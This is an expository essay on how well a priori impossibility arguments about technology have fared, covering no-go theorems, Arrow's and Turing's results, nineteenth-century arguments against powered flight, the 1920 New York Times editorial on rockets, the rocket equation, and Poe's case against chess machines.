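# The track record of a priori impossibility arguments about technology and society

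## What an a priori impossibility argument is, and how its record can be scored

An a priori impossibility argument uses definitions, logic, mathematics or accepted general laws, rather than trials, to argue that something cannot happen. People have used such arguments against flying machines, chess computers and planned economies, often before anyone had seriously tried them. Physicists call their formal version a no-go theorem. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of research on the foundations of quantum theory, defines it as a formal argument that a set of physically motivated assumptions is incompatible with certain predictions of a theory. Anyone who accepts the predictions must therefore reject at least one of the assumptions.

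Some of these arguments look foolish today, but others have stood for well over a century. The old cases are the obvious place to look for help in judging a new argument before the outcome is known. Reading them fairly takes some care, starting with deciding what counts as a case.

Forecasts and judgements of cost do not count as impossibility arguments. Someone who says "not within fifty years" accepts that the thing can happen and is predicting how soon. "Never worth it" is a claim about prices, which change. Either claim can be badly wrong even if the person making it hasn't misjudged what is possible. People use "never" for forecasts, judgements of cost and claims of impossibility, and when they say a machine will never do something, they have often not decided which they mean.

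### Four kinds of impossibility

"Impossible" also has several meanings. Logical impossibility is the strictest, and applies when a description contradicts itself. We can know without looking that no one will ever meet a married bachelor. Something is physically impossible if it conflicts with a law of nature, as would a refrigerator that kept food cold in a warm kitchen with no source of power. Technological impossibility is weaker, because no known law stands in the way and people merely lack the means, as they now do for a one-hour passenger flight from London to Sydney. Something is practically impossible when the means exist but the time, money or cooperation does not, as with counting every grain of sand on a beach.

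Claims that something is technologically or practically impossible implicitly apply only to their own time, because means and budgets change. An a priori impossibility argument claims that something can never be done, so it needs premises that will always hold, such as those about logic or natural law. An argument that uses the limits of its decade's engines to conclude that something will never be possible mistakes a technological impossibility for a permanent one.

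Telling the kinds apart can be hard. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, distinguishes three reasons for doubting that physics can progress further, one of them a proof of theoretical impossibility, and concludes that nobody can decide which kind of barrier physicists are facing. Her conclusion is about the frontier of fundamental physics, and it is often easier to tell with a particular machine, because somebody may build it.

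### Model, deduction and linking premise

Nearly all these arguments have the same three parts. The first is a model, a simplified or formal description of the thing in question. The second is a deduction that the outcome cannot occur in the model. The third is a linking premise, the assumption that the model covers every real way of getting the outcome.

Let *M* be the set of methods that the model describes, and *W* the set of methods open to people in the world. The deduction establishes that no method in *M* produces the outcome, while the prediction is that no method in *W* does. The prediction follows only if *W* lies wholly inside *M*, which the deduction does not show. A mathematician can check every line of the proof and find nothing wrong, and the prediction can still be false because a method that the model left out produces the outcome.

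The computer scientist Lipton (2009) argues in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?* that an impossibility proof is only as strong as its assumptions about what an attacker may do. He illustrates this with a cartoon in which the defenders of a wooden fort come under fire from burning arrows, and one of them asks whether the attackers are allowed to do that. Geometry has a similar example. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no one can divide every angle into three equal parts with a straightedge and compass. The problem becomes solvable with two marks on the straightedge or a piece of string, but the theorem still holds because it doesn't allow those tools. A carpenter who heard only that "trisecting angles is impossible" might wrongly conclude that no tools could do it.

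Sometimes the gap is between all instances of a problem and the instances people care about. Alan Turing proved that no single algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. This is a worst-case result, so many instances may still be easy. Lipton points out, for example, that a program whose only loops have fixed bounds must stop. A Microsoft project called Terminator has done well at finding programs that might hang an operating system. In the comments under Lipton's post, a mathematician who works on tilings objected that it is dangerous to dismiss such theorems as applying only to strange, impractical systems, since people who study tilings encounter them regularly. Both points are sound, because the importance of a worst-case result depends on which instances come up in practice, and the theorem doesn't establish that.

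The linking premise can also fail because people wanted something other than what the theorem excludes. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, discuss the US Forest Service, which in the mid-1990s had to plan land use around a proposed oil and gas lease in the Shoshone National Forest and involve quarrelling local interests in the decision. Kenneth Arrow had proved decades earlier that no procedure for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of fairness conditions. The service used participatory planning and got more sustainable plans out of it, even though Arrow's theorem appeared to rule out a fair way to decide. One reason this worked is that Arrow's proof allows people to rank the options in any order, while the legal process put the options into a natural order. The other is that the service needed a plan the parties would accept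 as fair and not challenge, which is less demanding than satisfying Arrow's conditions. Freeborn and colleagues compare the assumptions of such a theorem to the dials of a combination lock, where the proof shows that one setting fails to open it.

When a no-go theorem derives a contradiction, scientists have to judge what to give up or revise. Dardashti (2021) observes in *No-Go Theorems* that these theorems have stopped whole research programmes, which suggests that many scientists give up the goal. But Dardashti's doctoral thesis describes other ways to interpret the same contradiction, in which the physicist keeps the goal and revises a physical assumption, the theoretical framework or the mathematics used to express it.

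*Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (2015) argues that even Bell's theorem, a famous constraint on theories in which causes act only locally, is a no-go result only relative to a specified question. It applies when the question is whether a local theory of nature can recover the predictions of quantum mechanics. But some related results lose their force when the question is which physical systems people can build to reproduce quantum statistics by classical means. According to *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013), John Bell prefaced his theorem with an explanation of why earlier no-go theorems showed far less than physicists claimed.

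### Getting a testable claim out of an argument

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat an impossibility result as a kind of prediction, provided that believing it changes what one expects to see. The law of conservation of energy implies that no perpetual motion machine will ever work, and a single working machine would refute it.

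Philosophical arguments are rarely so easy to test, so the paper recommends extracting whatever part could turn out false. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that artificial intelligence is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of a certain statement about itself. This puts no limit on what the machine can do, so there is nothing to test. Armstrong and colleagues use the intuition behind the argument to derive the weaker claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. They then look for the hidden premise, an assumption the argument needs but does not state. Lucas's hidden premise is that a real program on a real computer behaves more like an ideal reasoner who instantly knows everything provable in its system than like a person.

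Extracting the exact claim from an argument can show that it rules out very little. Bruce Edmonds argued from mathematical results on search and learning that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. This is compatible with a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever encounter, which is all most people would ask of AI, although the claim seems at first to rule out AI altogether.

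The procedure has a weakness of its own, visible in the paper's treatment of John Searle. Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980 imagines a person who follows written rules to produce Chinese replies without understanding a word, and concludes that a computer running a program does not understand either. Searle expressly allowed that such a computer might match all human behaviour. From the intuitions around the argument Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless extract three predictions:

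- philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help in designing better AI
- the symbol-based AI of Searle's day would not succeed
- a project using brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies the mind's functions, other things being equal

Armstrong and colleagues mark the first two predictions correct, citing the field's move away from symbolic AI, and the third too early to judge. This is generous, because the move supports the second prediction but it is hard to see how it supports the first. Predictions that something "may help" or that self-reference is "a problem" can also hardly fail. Armstrong and colleagues do warn against reshaping an argument according to how much one likes it, and they accept that its author may disown the extracted version. It is safer to score the author's claim and the extracted version separately,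 so that a success for the modest version doesn't count as a success for the bold one.

### Scoring a case

A fair score then rests on four questions.

1. What exactly did the author rule out? The wording of the time governs. Armstrong and colleagues advise ignoring an author's later clarifications, since people misremember their own failed predictions as successes.
2. On which premises? This includes the linking premise and anything else left unsaid.
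3. What happened? The evidence here is lopsided. One working example refutes a claim of impossibility, while any number of years without one leaves it merely standing, and it deserves more credit for standing if capable people have tried hard to knock it over.
4. Was the author right for the stated reason? Someone can reach a true conclusion from a false premise, which is luck. The converse also occurs: Armstrong and colleagues credit Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, with being often "right for the right reasons" while pushing the conclusions too far.

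Hindsight distorts all four answers, so the scorer has to judge whether a premise was reasonable by what was known at the time. Wantzel does well on all four. He made an exact claim and stated the rules of construction, and generations of amateurs have failed to get around his result for the reason he gave.

### Why lists of failed predictions mislead

Most people know this history through lists of experts who said "never". A list hosted by Bilkent University is typical. It includes the radio pioneer Lee de Forest on voyages to the moon, the *New York Times* on rockets, and an unnamed Boeing engineer who supposedly announced that no one would ever build a bigger plane. The entries shown give a speaker and perhaps a year, but no source. (The Boeing engineer also appears at the head of a section in the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, still unnamed.)

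Even with perfect sourcing, such a list could not yield a failure rate. Suppose experts declare a thousand schemes impossible and are right about 990 of them. A list of the ten mistakes would show the experts wrong every time, although their real error rate was one per cent. Nobody compiles the other 990, because a machine that failed as predicted is less interesting to read about. Lipton's examples have the same limitation. They are "personal favorites", so they are good evidence of how impossibility arguments fail but not of how often they do. Lipton has also lost the citation for one of them, a proof that no chemical rocket could reach orbit.

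People also cite failed impossibility arguments to dismiss new doubts. Scientific American's *Scientific Papers—Dr. Lardner and Newspapers* reproduces a defence of John Ericsson's plan to drive ships by hot air instead of steam, which some scientific papers doubted would work. The defender replied that in 1835 the eminent Dr. Lardner had "demonstrated the impracticability" of crossing the Atlantic by steam, and that some people in Bristol then built the *Great Western* and crossed it. This reply doesn't address any particular doubt about hot air. Ericsson's engines proved too weak, and steam replaced them.

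### What Kelvin wrote about flying

"Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible", attributed to the physicist William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, is a standard entry on these lists. The Bilkent list dates it to 1895, and a page of quotations at the University of St Andrews has Kelvin "speaking in 1895" without naming the occasion. Lipton gives a longer wording, doubts that Kelvin said it or had a real proof, and declines to count it. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* marks the line as a misquotation with no known authentic source.

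A letter does survive in which Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society. In late 1896 the society was close to extinction, and its new honorary secretary, the kite pioneer B. F. S. Baden-Powell, wrote to leading scientists asking them to join. Pritchard prints Kelvin's reply of 8 December in full, with a facsimile, in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*. Kelvin wrote that he had been interested in Baden-Powell's kites but had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning", and that he expected no good results from the trials then under way. In a 1902 newspaper interview he went further and predicted that no balloon or aeroplane would ever be practically successful.

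Kelvin was wrong more than once. But his letter expresses only disbelief, without premises or a deduction, and his 1902 remark is a forecast about practical success. Neither is an a priori impossibility argument, so neither can show that such arguments fail. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, who wrote *Is the Airship Coming?*, is a better candidate because he at least gave reasons.

Kelvin published a real claim of impossibility in 1851, and Today in Science History gives the source. He wrote that it is "impossible for a self-acting machine, unaided by any external agency", to move heat from a colder body to a hotter one. Such a machine would be a refrigerator that runs without a power supply, and nobody has built one yet.

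## Aeroplanes and space rockets

Kelvin gave no reasons for his lack of faith in the aeroplane, but Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, had given reasons in 1888 for thinking that no machine could ever lift both itself and a person into the air. LeConte gave figures for nearly every step of his argument, so it is unusually easy to check against what happened.

### LeConte's fifty-pound limit

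LeConte started from the way strength and weight change with size. A muscle's strength depends on the area of its cross-section, so an animal that doubles in every dimension becomes four times as strong. Its weight depends on its volume, and becomes eight times as great. Every enlargement leaves the animal weaker for its weight, and at some size it can no longer get off the ground. LeConte then tried to show that any machine able to carry a person lies beyond that size:

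1. Flying animals stop at about fifty pounds. Natural selection has had ages to produce a heavier one and has failed, so fifty pounds must be close to the limit.
2. No machine that people can hope to build will be even half as effective as a bird of the same weight. The limit for machines therefore can't be higher than fifty pounds.
3. A machine with its fuel and engineer must weigh at least three or four hundred pounds. A bird's "directing engineer" is a brain of perhaps an ounce, while a machine needs a man of 150 pounds.

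LeConte ended *A Flying Machine*, in Popular Science, by asking rhetorically whether this demonstrated that a true flying machine is "physically impossible". He meant a machine that raises, sustains and propels itself, which excludes gliders and balloons.

His estimate of the minimum weight was about right for the machine that eventually flew, but the supposed limit was too low. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 weighed about 605 pounds empty and 750 with a pilot, which is fifteen times that limit.

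In 1894 Octave Chanute, an American engineer who had spent years collecting the results of other people's flying experiments, compared engines with muscle. The table shows his figures alongside those for the Wrights' petrol engine, which weighed about 180 pounds and gave 12 horsepower.

| Source of power | Weight per horsepower |
|---|---|
| Lightest steam engines in use, 1890 | 60 lb |
| Flight muscles of a bird, ordinary flight | 20 lb |
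| The Wrights' petrol engine, 1903 | 15 lb |
| Lawrence Hargrave's steam engine, by 1894 | 10.7 lb |
| Hiram Maxim's steam engine, by 1894 | 8 lb |
| Flight muscles of a bird, briefly, when rising | 5 to 6 lb |

LeConte was right about the engines of his day. Two years after he wrote, the lightest steam engines in use still weighed three times as much per horsepower as a bird's muscles in ordinary flight. But his premise covered every engine that people "may hope to make", and he had no evidence about future ones. Six years after he wrote, Maxim had an engine that weighed less than half as much as bird muscle producing the same steady power.

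LeConte withdrew the argument in 1894, before the Wrights flew, and identified two errors in it. He had overlooked that an engine can release energy faster than an animal's body can. He had also assumed that a machine's wings, like a bird's, would have to both hold it up and drive it forward. A machine can instead keep its wings still and use a propeller for thrust.

Chanute's estimates for a one-man machine show how much this separation helps. Flapping reverses the strain on a wing at every beat, so the wing has to be strong and therefore heavy. Chanute estimated the structure and the man would make up three quarters of the weight of a flapping machine, but only half the weight of a fixed-wing one. He thought either kind could hold up about 100 pounds per horsepower. That leaves 25 pounds per horsepower for the engine and its fuel in the flapping machine and 50 pounds in the fixed-wing one.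 By 1894 several engines were comfortably within both limits.

The Flyer carried only about 62 pounds per horsepower, less than Chanute expected. It flew anyway because its engine made up less than a quarter of its total weight.

LeConte's fifty-pound limit would have been wrong even if engines had never improved. In 1979 Bryan Allen pedalled an aircraft called the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel. The aircraft weighed about 70 pounds and Allen about twice that, so human muscle alone kept about 210 pounds in the air, some four times the limit. LeConte had assumed that the best design evolution had produced was the best possible, but the Albatross flew with a wingspan of nearly a hundred feet, which no animal has ever grown.

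Since LeConte wrote in 1888, fossil hunters have found *Argentavis*, an extinct South American bird that probably weighed around 150 pounds, and the largest pterosaurs seem to have been heavier still. He could not have known this, but his inference from "no living bird is heavier" to "no flying animal can be heavier" was weak even then, because birds might not grow larger for many reasons besides physics.

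### Newcomb's doubled flying machine

The astronomer Simon Newcomb applied the same geometry to wings in *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901). He imagined two flying machines of identical design, one twice the size of the other in every dimension. The larger machine has eight times the weight but only four times the wing area, and its engine gives between four and eight times the power. Thinner parts would save weight but would be weaker.

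Newcomb concluded that the first successful flying machine would be as small as possible. It would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought that carrying even one man would require the discovery of a new metal or a new force.

Newcomb specified that a sheet of the metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick should weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tonnes, which is close, but it would have been far too flexible. The Wrights didn't need such a metal because they got stiffness from the structure of their aeroplane. They set two cloth-covered wings with wooden frames one above the other and braced them together with wire. Their wings also had only about an eighth of the area of Newcomb's sheet.

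Newcomb returned to the subject in an October 1903 article in the magazine the *Independent*. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the article, describes an inventor who makes a flyer small enough to fit in a match case and able to carry a button around the room. The inventor doubles the machine's size and finds it can lift two or three buttons, but never more than four. Newcomb then asked how many times the inventor could double its size before it could no longer lift itself.

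He left the question open, but it takes only a little algebra to answer. If the first machine weighs *m* and its button weighs *b*, the wings lift *m* + *b*. On Newcomb's assumptions, the wings of a machine *n* times as large in every dimension lift *n*²(*m* + *b*), while the machine alone weighs *n*³*m*, so it can't fly if *n* exceeds 1 + *b*/*m*. If the button weighs twice as much as the first machine, a machine three times the size can only just lift itself, and anything larger can't fly. A machine for a person would have to be more than a hundred times as large as one that fits in a match case, so on this reasoning human flight is hopeless.

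However, this argument proves too much, because it would also rule out condors, which are known to fly. A condor's wingspan is more than two hundred times that of a housefly, and a housefly can't carry two hundred times its own weight. Newcomb himself mentioned the condor in 1901 as the end of the series of flying animals, adding that it is said to fly with difficulty after a heavy meal.

His hidden premise is that the large machine and the small one fly at the same speed. The lift on a wing is

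*L* = ½ *ρ* *v*² *S* *C*

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the wing area and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and tilt. Doubling the machine multiplies *S* by four, and the lift has to grow eightfold to match the weight. The factor *v*² must therefore double, which means that the speed must rise by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. A machine a hundred times as large has to fly ten times as fast. This is demanding but hardly absurd, because a condor does fly a good deal faster than a fly.

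Chanute published figures in 1894 that show this trade-off. By his calculation, a swallow has 3.62 square feet of wing per pound of weight and must fly at 23 miles per hour to stay up with its wings tilted at three degrees. A male duck has only 0.44 square feet per pound and needs 66 miles per hour at the same tilt. The duck has about an eighth of the swallow's wing area per pound and flies nearly three times as fast, as the equation requires. Chanute advised builders to keep their machines within the range of fast-flying birds. The Flyer was within that range, with 510 square feet of wing for its 750 pounds, or 0.68 square feet per pound.

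A fully loaded Boeing 747-400 carries about a hundred times as much weight per square foot of wing as the Wright Flyer did. It cruises nearly nineteen times as fast, in air about a third as dense. Since lift is proportional to air density and the square of speed, each square foot of wing can produce roughly 19²/3 times as much lift, or a little over a hundred times.

Flying faster takes more power, and here Newcomb had a point. If the doubled machine keeps the same ratio of lift to drag, it has eight times the drag and flies 1.41 times as fast, so it needs about 11 times the power. On Newcomb's own estimate, its engine provides less than eight times. Each enlargement therefore makes flight harder, and with a given type of engine every design has a largest size at which it will fly. But that size can't be worked out from geometry alone. Finding out whether it is closer to the size of an insect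 or an airliner requires measurements of lift, drag and engine weight, the sort of data Chanute had been collecting.

Chanute also accepted the scaling law and recommended building as small as possible. He expected that flying machines would seldom carry more than three to ten passengers and would never compete with ships and railways on cost. Although he had answered Newcomb's objection in advance, he too misjudged how far better engines and stronger materials would raise the limit. His error was more excusable than Newcomb's because he presented his claims about size and cost as forecasts.

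Newcomb noted in 1903 that the scaling law works in the opposite direction for ships and balloons. Doubling a balloon's dimensions gives it eight times the lifting power and only four times the resistance at a given speed. He thought that if people were ever to travel by air with the means then known, it would have to be in airships. Large airships carried passengers for some decades, but aeroplanes replaced them.

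### How an aeroplane comes down

Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* reprints another objection from the 1903 article. Newcomb asked his readers to imagine the owner of an aeroplane "darting through the air at a speed of several hundred feet per second". He argued that only speed keeps the machine up, so it begins to fall when the pilot slows down and falls "a dead mass" once it stops. He doubted that even the most imaginative inventor had solved this problem on paper. The article appeared on 22 October, eight weeks before the Wrights flew.

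Chanute had published an answer nine years earlier, in 1894. He wrote that a machine could land as a bird does, by tilting its wings back near the ground to get the most lift and the most drag, and then levelling out. Tilting the wing raises *C* in the lift equation, so the machine can stay up at a lower speed. Tripling *C* reduces the speed needed to 58 per cent of the original. Chanute gave the best angle as about 36 degrees, which is far too steep for a real wing, but pilots still land in essentially this way.

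Chanute expected landing to be among the last problems solved, and he thought the simpler method of skimming down onto soft ground at 20 to 40 miles per hour "somewhat dangerous". But he thought all the difficulties could be overcome. He worried most about keeping the machine balanced in gusty air, and he recommended learning to do that in gliders before adding an engine. The Wrights did roughly this. In the autumn of 1902, a year before Newcomb asked how anyone could land, they made hundreds of glides, each ending in some kind of landing.

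An aeroplane can touch the ground while still moving and slide or roll to a halt, but Newcomb had assumed that it must stop in the air. He had made a similar assumption in 1901, when he wrote that a flying machine would fall like a wounded bird the moment its engine failed. An aeroplane can glide without its engine, and a competent pilot can usually choose a field to land in.

Newcomb's objections also rest on conflicting assumptions about speed. His scaling argument holds only if the machine flies no faster than the match-case flyer, but in the landing objection he assumes it moves at several hundred feet per second. At that speed, even a small wing would have lifted a lot of weight. The Wright Flyer flew at about 44 feet per second.

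### What Newcomb ruled out

Beaty (1999), in the mailing-list post *Re: Newcomb's paper*, collects several of Newcomb's statements on flight, which vary in strength. In 1903 Newcomb expressed doubt, writing that the pilot's 150 pounds of dead weight "may well prove an insurmountable obstacle". In a passage that Beaty dates to 1906, he considered it as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be that "no possible combination of known substances, known forms of machinery" and known forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances.

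By writing "known", Newcomb limited his claim to the means of his time, with which he thought flight was technologically impossible. He never claimed that human flight contradicts the laws of nature, and Today in Science History quotes him in 1903 as thinking it quite likely that in the twentieth century natural forces would carry people between continents faster than any bird.

The qualification makes the claim more modest, but the claim is still wrong. The Flyer was made of spruce, muslin, wire, bicycle chain and a petrol engine, all of them familiar in 1901. If Beaty's date is right, the strongest version of the claim also appeared after Wilbur Wright had flown 24 miles in a single flight in October 1905.

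Newcomb can be partly forgiven for not noticing the Wrights' flights of December 1903. Few people yet appreciated them in March 1904, when Popular Science Monthly published a survey of aeronautics by Chanute. That excuse was gone by 1911, when Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled, with some relish, the "demonstration" that flight was impossible.

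Explanations of Newcomb's mistake vary. In a 1962 essay reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), the science writer Arthur C. Clarke observed that the basic facts of aeronautics were already available when Newcomb "proved" flight impossible. Beaty recalls an analysis that mainly blamed Newcomb's failure to foresee light petrol engines, but also found that an efficient steam engine would have been enough once a couple of other mistakes were corrected. Chanute's figures support Clarke's explanation, since Maxim's steam engine of 1894 was lighter for its power than the engine the Wrights used. Newcomb therefore needed only to look up existing figures.

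### Pushing against a vacuum

In January 1920 the Smithsonian Institution announced that Robert Goddard, a physics professor at Clark College in Massachusetts, had designed a rocket that might reach the moon. The announcement accompanied his treatise *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919), which is mostly about sending instruments into the upper atmosphere. It also includes a mathematical exercise about sending an unmanned rocket with several charges to the moon.

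The *New York Times* responded on 13 January with an editorial, "A Severe Strain on Credulity". Its anonymous writer accused Goddard of forgetting what every high-school pupil knows, that a rocket needs "something better than a vacuum against which to react". The writer argued that once the rocket had left the atmosphere, further explosions would neither speed it up nor keep it going.

Most people who quote the editorial stop there. In the full text, the only thing the editorial calls impossible is for a rocket to produce thrust in a vacuum. It begins by calling the rocket "practicable" for exploring the upper atmosphere, and ends by granting that it "may reach the moon" if it gets up enough speed before leaving the air and Goddard aims it well. Wright's *Trust the Science!* reprints the full text but introduces it as an explanation of why the rocket could not, even in theory, reach the moon.

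That claim is false, and the law of action and reaction, to which the writer appealed, is the reason. A rocket drives gas backwards and the gas drives the rocket forwards. The surrounding air plays no part in this exchange. If a rocket of 1,000 kilograms fires out one kilogram of gas at 2,500 metres per second, it gains about 2.5 metres per second, with or without air. The air actually gets in the way a little. The full expression for thrust is

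*F* = *qu* + (*p* − *p*₀)*A*

where *q* is the mass of gas leaving each second, *u* its speed, *p* its pressure at the mouth of the nozzle, *p*₀ the pressure outside and *A* the area of the mouth. In a vacuum *p*₀ is zero, so the thrust is at its greatest.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor*, Goddard showed by experiment in 1916 that a rocket works in a vacuum, and he described the experiments in the treatise. So the editorial writer relied on a half-remembered principle to deny a result that the treatise reported.

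Goddard (1921) replied to his critics a year later in *That Moon Rocket Proposition*. He had heard people express surprise that the Smithsonian could support anything as absurd as motion "by reaction against nothing". He reported that the push on the rocket was greater at one fifteen-hundredth of normal air pressure than at full pressure.

Most of the reply was about G. F. Morrell, who had written about the rocket in the *Graphic*, a British weekly. Clark University's *Goddard in the Press* records that Morrell judged a trip to the moon "impossible" by Goddard's methods. He thought that air friction would make the rocket red-hot for most of the first hundred miles and then burn it up, that nobody could aim it from one moving body at another, and that no instruments would survive the fall back to earth.

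Goddard replied that the heating would occur if the rocket travelled at high speed the whole way and the air were as thick throughout as at sea level. But his rocket would stay below 2,000 feet per second for the first twenty miles, by which height the air pressure has fallen to one per cent of its sea-level value. It would reach 6.4 miles per second, the speed that worried Morrell, only above 700 miles, where there is practically no air.

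The rocket could be aimed because astronomers know the motions of the earth and moon well enough to predict eclipses years ahead, and small sideways bursts could correct its course. Instruments could come down by parachute. In 1904 some instruments survived a fall of more than ten miles from a balloon even without a parachute.

Goddard died in 1945. The *Times* withdrew its objection on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the moon. It said that further experiment had confirmed Newton's findings and added, "The Times regrets the error."

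### The fuel that stays behind

The best numerical argument against spaceflight was a comparison of energies. Popular histories attribute it to Alexander William Bickerton, a chemist who taught in New Zealand, and date it to 1926. In March of that year Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, but it weighed ten pounds and rose only 41 feet, so it provided little evidence against the argument.

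In 1935 Kickshaws set out the argument with figures in *Random Notes*, a light-hearted column in a New Zealand newspaper. A projectile needs a speed of about seven miles per second to leave the earth for good, and at that speed each gram carries just over 15,000 calories of energy. Dynamite, which Kickshaws called the most powerful force in the world, supplies only 1,500 calories per gram. Even with nothing else to push, a stick of dynamite therefore has a tenth of the energy it needs to escape, so the proposal seemed "basically impossible" to Kickshaws. He thought people would have to wait for an explosive about fifty times as strong.

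The arithmetic is correct. Escape speed is 11.2 kilometres per second, and half its square gives a kinetic energy of about 63,000 joules, or 15,000 calories, per gram. No known chemical fuel supplies that much. Hydrogen burned with oxygen, among the best fuels that rockets use, yields about 3,200 calories per gram of the mixture, roughly a fifth of the requirement.

The linking premise, that each gram of fuel must supply the energy for its own escape, is false. Most of the fuel burns at low altitude or low speed, and its exhaust stays behind after pushing forward whatever remains on board.

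The rocket equation gives the exact trade. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published it in 1903 in a journal that the authorities promptly seized because of a different article. Each time a rocket throws out a small fraction of its current mass, its speed rises by that fraction of the exhaust speed *u*. Adding up all the small gains gives

*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)

where *m*₀ is the mass at the start, *m*₁ the mass left when the fuel is gone, and ln the natural logarithm.

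The weak explosive in the argument releases 1,500 calories per gram. If all of that energy drove the gas backwards, the gas would leave at about 3.5 kilometres per second. To reach 11.2 kilometres per second, the rocket would need a mass ratio of e^(11.2/3.5), or about 24.5, so each kilogram that escapes needs 23.5 kilograms of fuel. That fuel releases about 35 million calories. The escaping kilogram needs 15 million of them, and the other 20 million go into the exhaust.

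None of the exhaust has to escape the earth. When the last of the fuel burns, the rocket is moving at 11.2 kilometres per second and expels gas backwards at 3.5 relative to itself, so the gas moves away from the earth at 7.7. That is too slow to escape, and the earlier exhaust is slower still.

Real engines waste energy. Goddard based his first calculations, in 1912 and 1913, on smokeless powder and an assumed efficiency of 50 per cent. At that efficiency, the explosive in the argument gives an exhaust speed of about 2.5 kilometres per second and a mass ratio of about 88. Gravity and air resistance raise the required ratio further. Because a rocket's final speed depends on the logarithm of its mass ratio, a low exhaust speed requires a very large mass ratio, but it never makes escape impossible.

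The weight of tanks and engines also sets a limit. Suppose they weigh a tenth as much as the fuel. A single-stage rocket with 23.5 kilograms of fuel for each kilogram left after the fuel is burned would need 2.35 kilograms of tanks and engines, which is more than the one kilogram left. It therefore can't reach escape speed, even with no payload.

Goddard's multiple charges avoid this problem. With the same fuel and materials, a three-stage rocket weighs about 46 kilograms at launch for each kilogram it sends off, if each stage supplies a third of the speed and drops away when its fuel is gone. The Saturn V that carried Apollo 11 weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and sent roughly 45 tonnes towards the moon, or one tonne in every 64.

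Several of Kickshaws's other worries came from picturing the spacecraft as a shell fired from a gun. He compared the initial shock to a blow fifty times as hard as being hit by a cannon shell. He wondered whether rockets might help, but thought the distance to the moon was too short for passengers to survive the acceleration. But a rocket accelerating steadily at three times gravity, which trained people tolerate, reaches 11.2 kilometres per second in a little over six minutes, after covering about 1,300 miles of a journey of some 250,000.

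He also expected returning travellers to burn up in the atmosphere or bury themselves in the ground, since no parachute could slow them down from such a speed. He was right about the parachute, but the Apollo capsules survived re-entry at about 11 kilometres per second because most of their energy went into heating the air around them, and a shield that charred and wore away protected the crew from the rest. The parachutes opened only for the last few miles.

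## Machines that play chess

Edgar Allan Poe thought he had proved from the nature of calculation that no machine could play chess, whereas the objections to aeroplanes and rockets were about weight, speed and energy.

Poe was writing about the Turk, a life-sized figure in Turkish dress that sat behind a large box and beat nearly everyone who played chess against it. Baron Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian nobleman, built it in 1769, and by the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel was exhibiting it in the United States. Before each game Maelzel opened the box to display wheels and levers, but a strong player was hiding inside. *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997) reprints the essay in which Poe set out to expose the trick.

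### Poe's two arguments

Poe compared the Turk with the calculating machine of the English mathematician Charles Babbage. He wrote that a calculation is "fixed and determinate". The data determine the first step, which determines the second, and so on to the answer, so it is easy to imagine a machine carrying out the steps in order. But he argued that no move in chess necessarily follows from the one before. A few moves into a game, different spectators would advise different moves, and everything depends on the players' judgement. Even if the machine's own moves were fixed, the opponent's free choices would disrupt them. Poe concluded that a mind must be controlling the Turk, and that this was "susceptible of a mathematical demonstration, a priori".

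In 1821 Willis argued in *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player of Mr. De Kempelen* that the movements of a mechanism are "necessarily limited and uniform" and can't adapt to the changing circumstances of a game.

Poe was right that the rules of chess usually leave a player several legal moves, but a further rule can pick one of them. For example, a machine could list the legal moves in a standard order and play the first. Its move would be settled in every position, so it would be as determinate as Babbage's machine. It would play terribly, but Poe's argument was supposed to show that no machine could play chess, even badly. The opponent's free will doesn't prevent this either, because each of the opponent's moves gives the machine new data to calculate from.

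Poe assumes, without saying so, that a machine must run through a single fixed sequence of movements, as a music box does. His own essay contains a counterexample, a mechanical magician built by M. Maillardet that answered whichever of its prepared questions a spectator put in a drawer. Babbage later argued in his memoirs that an automaton could play any game of skill. By 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built a machine that could play one simple chess ending, king and rook against king. Shannon (1950) recounts in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that the machine forced checkmate however its human opponent played.

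Poe's second argument was that the Turk could not be a true machine because it sometimes lost. He reasoned that once an inventor had found the principle by which a machine could play chess, extending it would let the machine win a game, and extending it further would let it win every game. He thought no inventor would stop halfway, so a true machine would always win.

Shannon called this a clear non sequitur. Poe was partly right, because going from winning some games to playing perfectly may require no new principle. A machine could in theory play perfectly by simply following every possible line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. But this would take impossibly long. Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ such lines from the opening position, and wrote that a machine examining one every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (The correct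 figure is about 10¹⁰⁶ years.)

Even perfect play wouldn't guarantee a win, since two perfect machines could not both win against each other. Shannon imagined a game between two perfect players in which they draw for colours, look at the pieces for a moment, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw.

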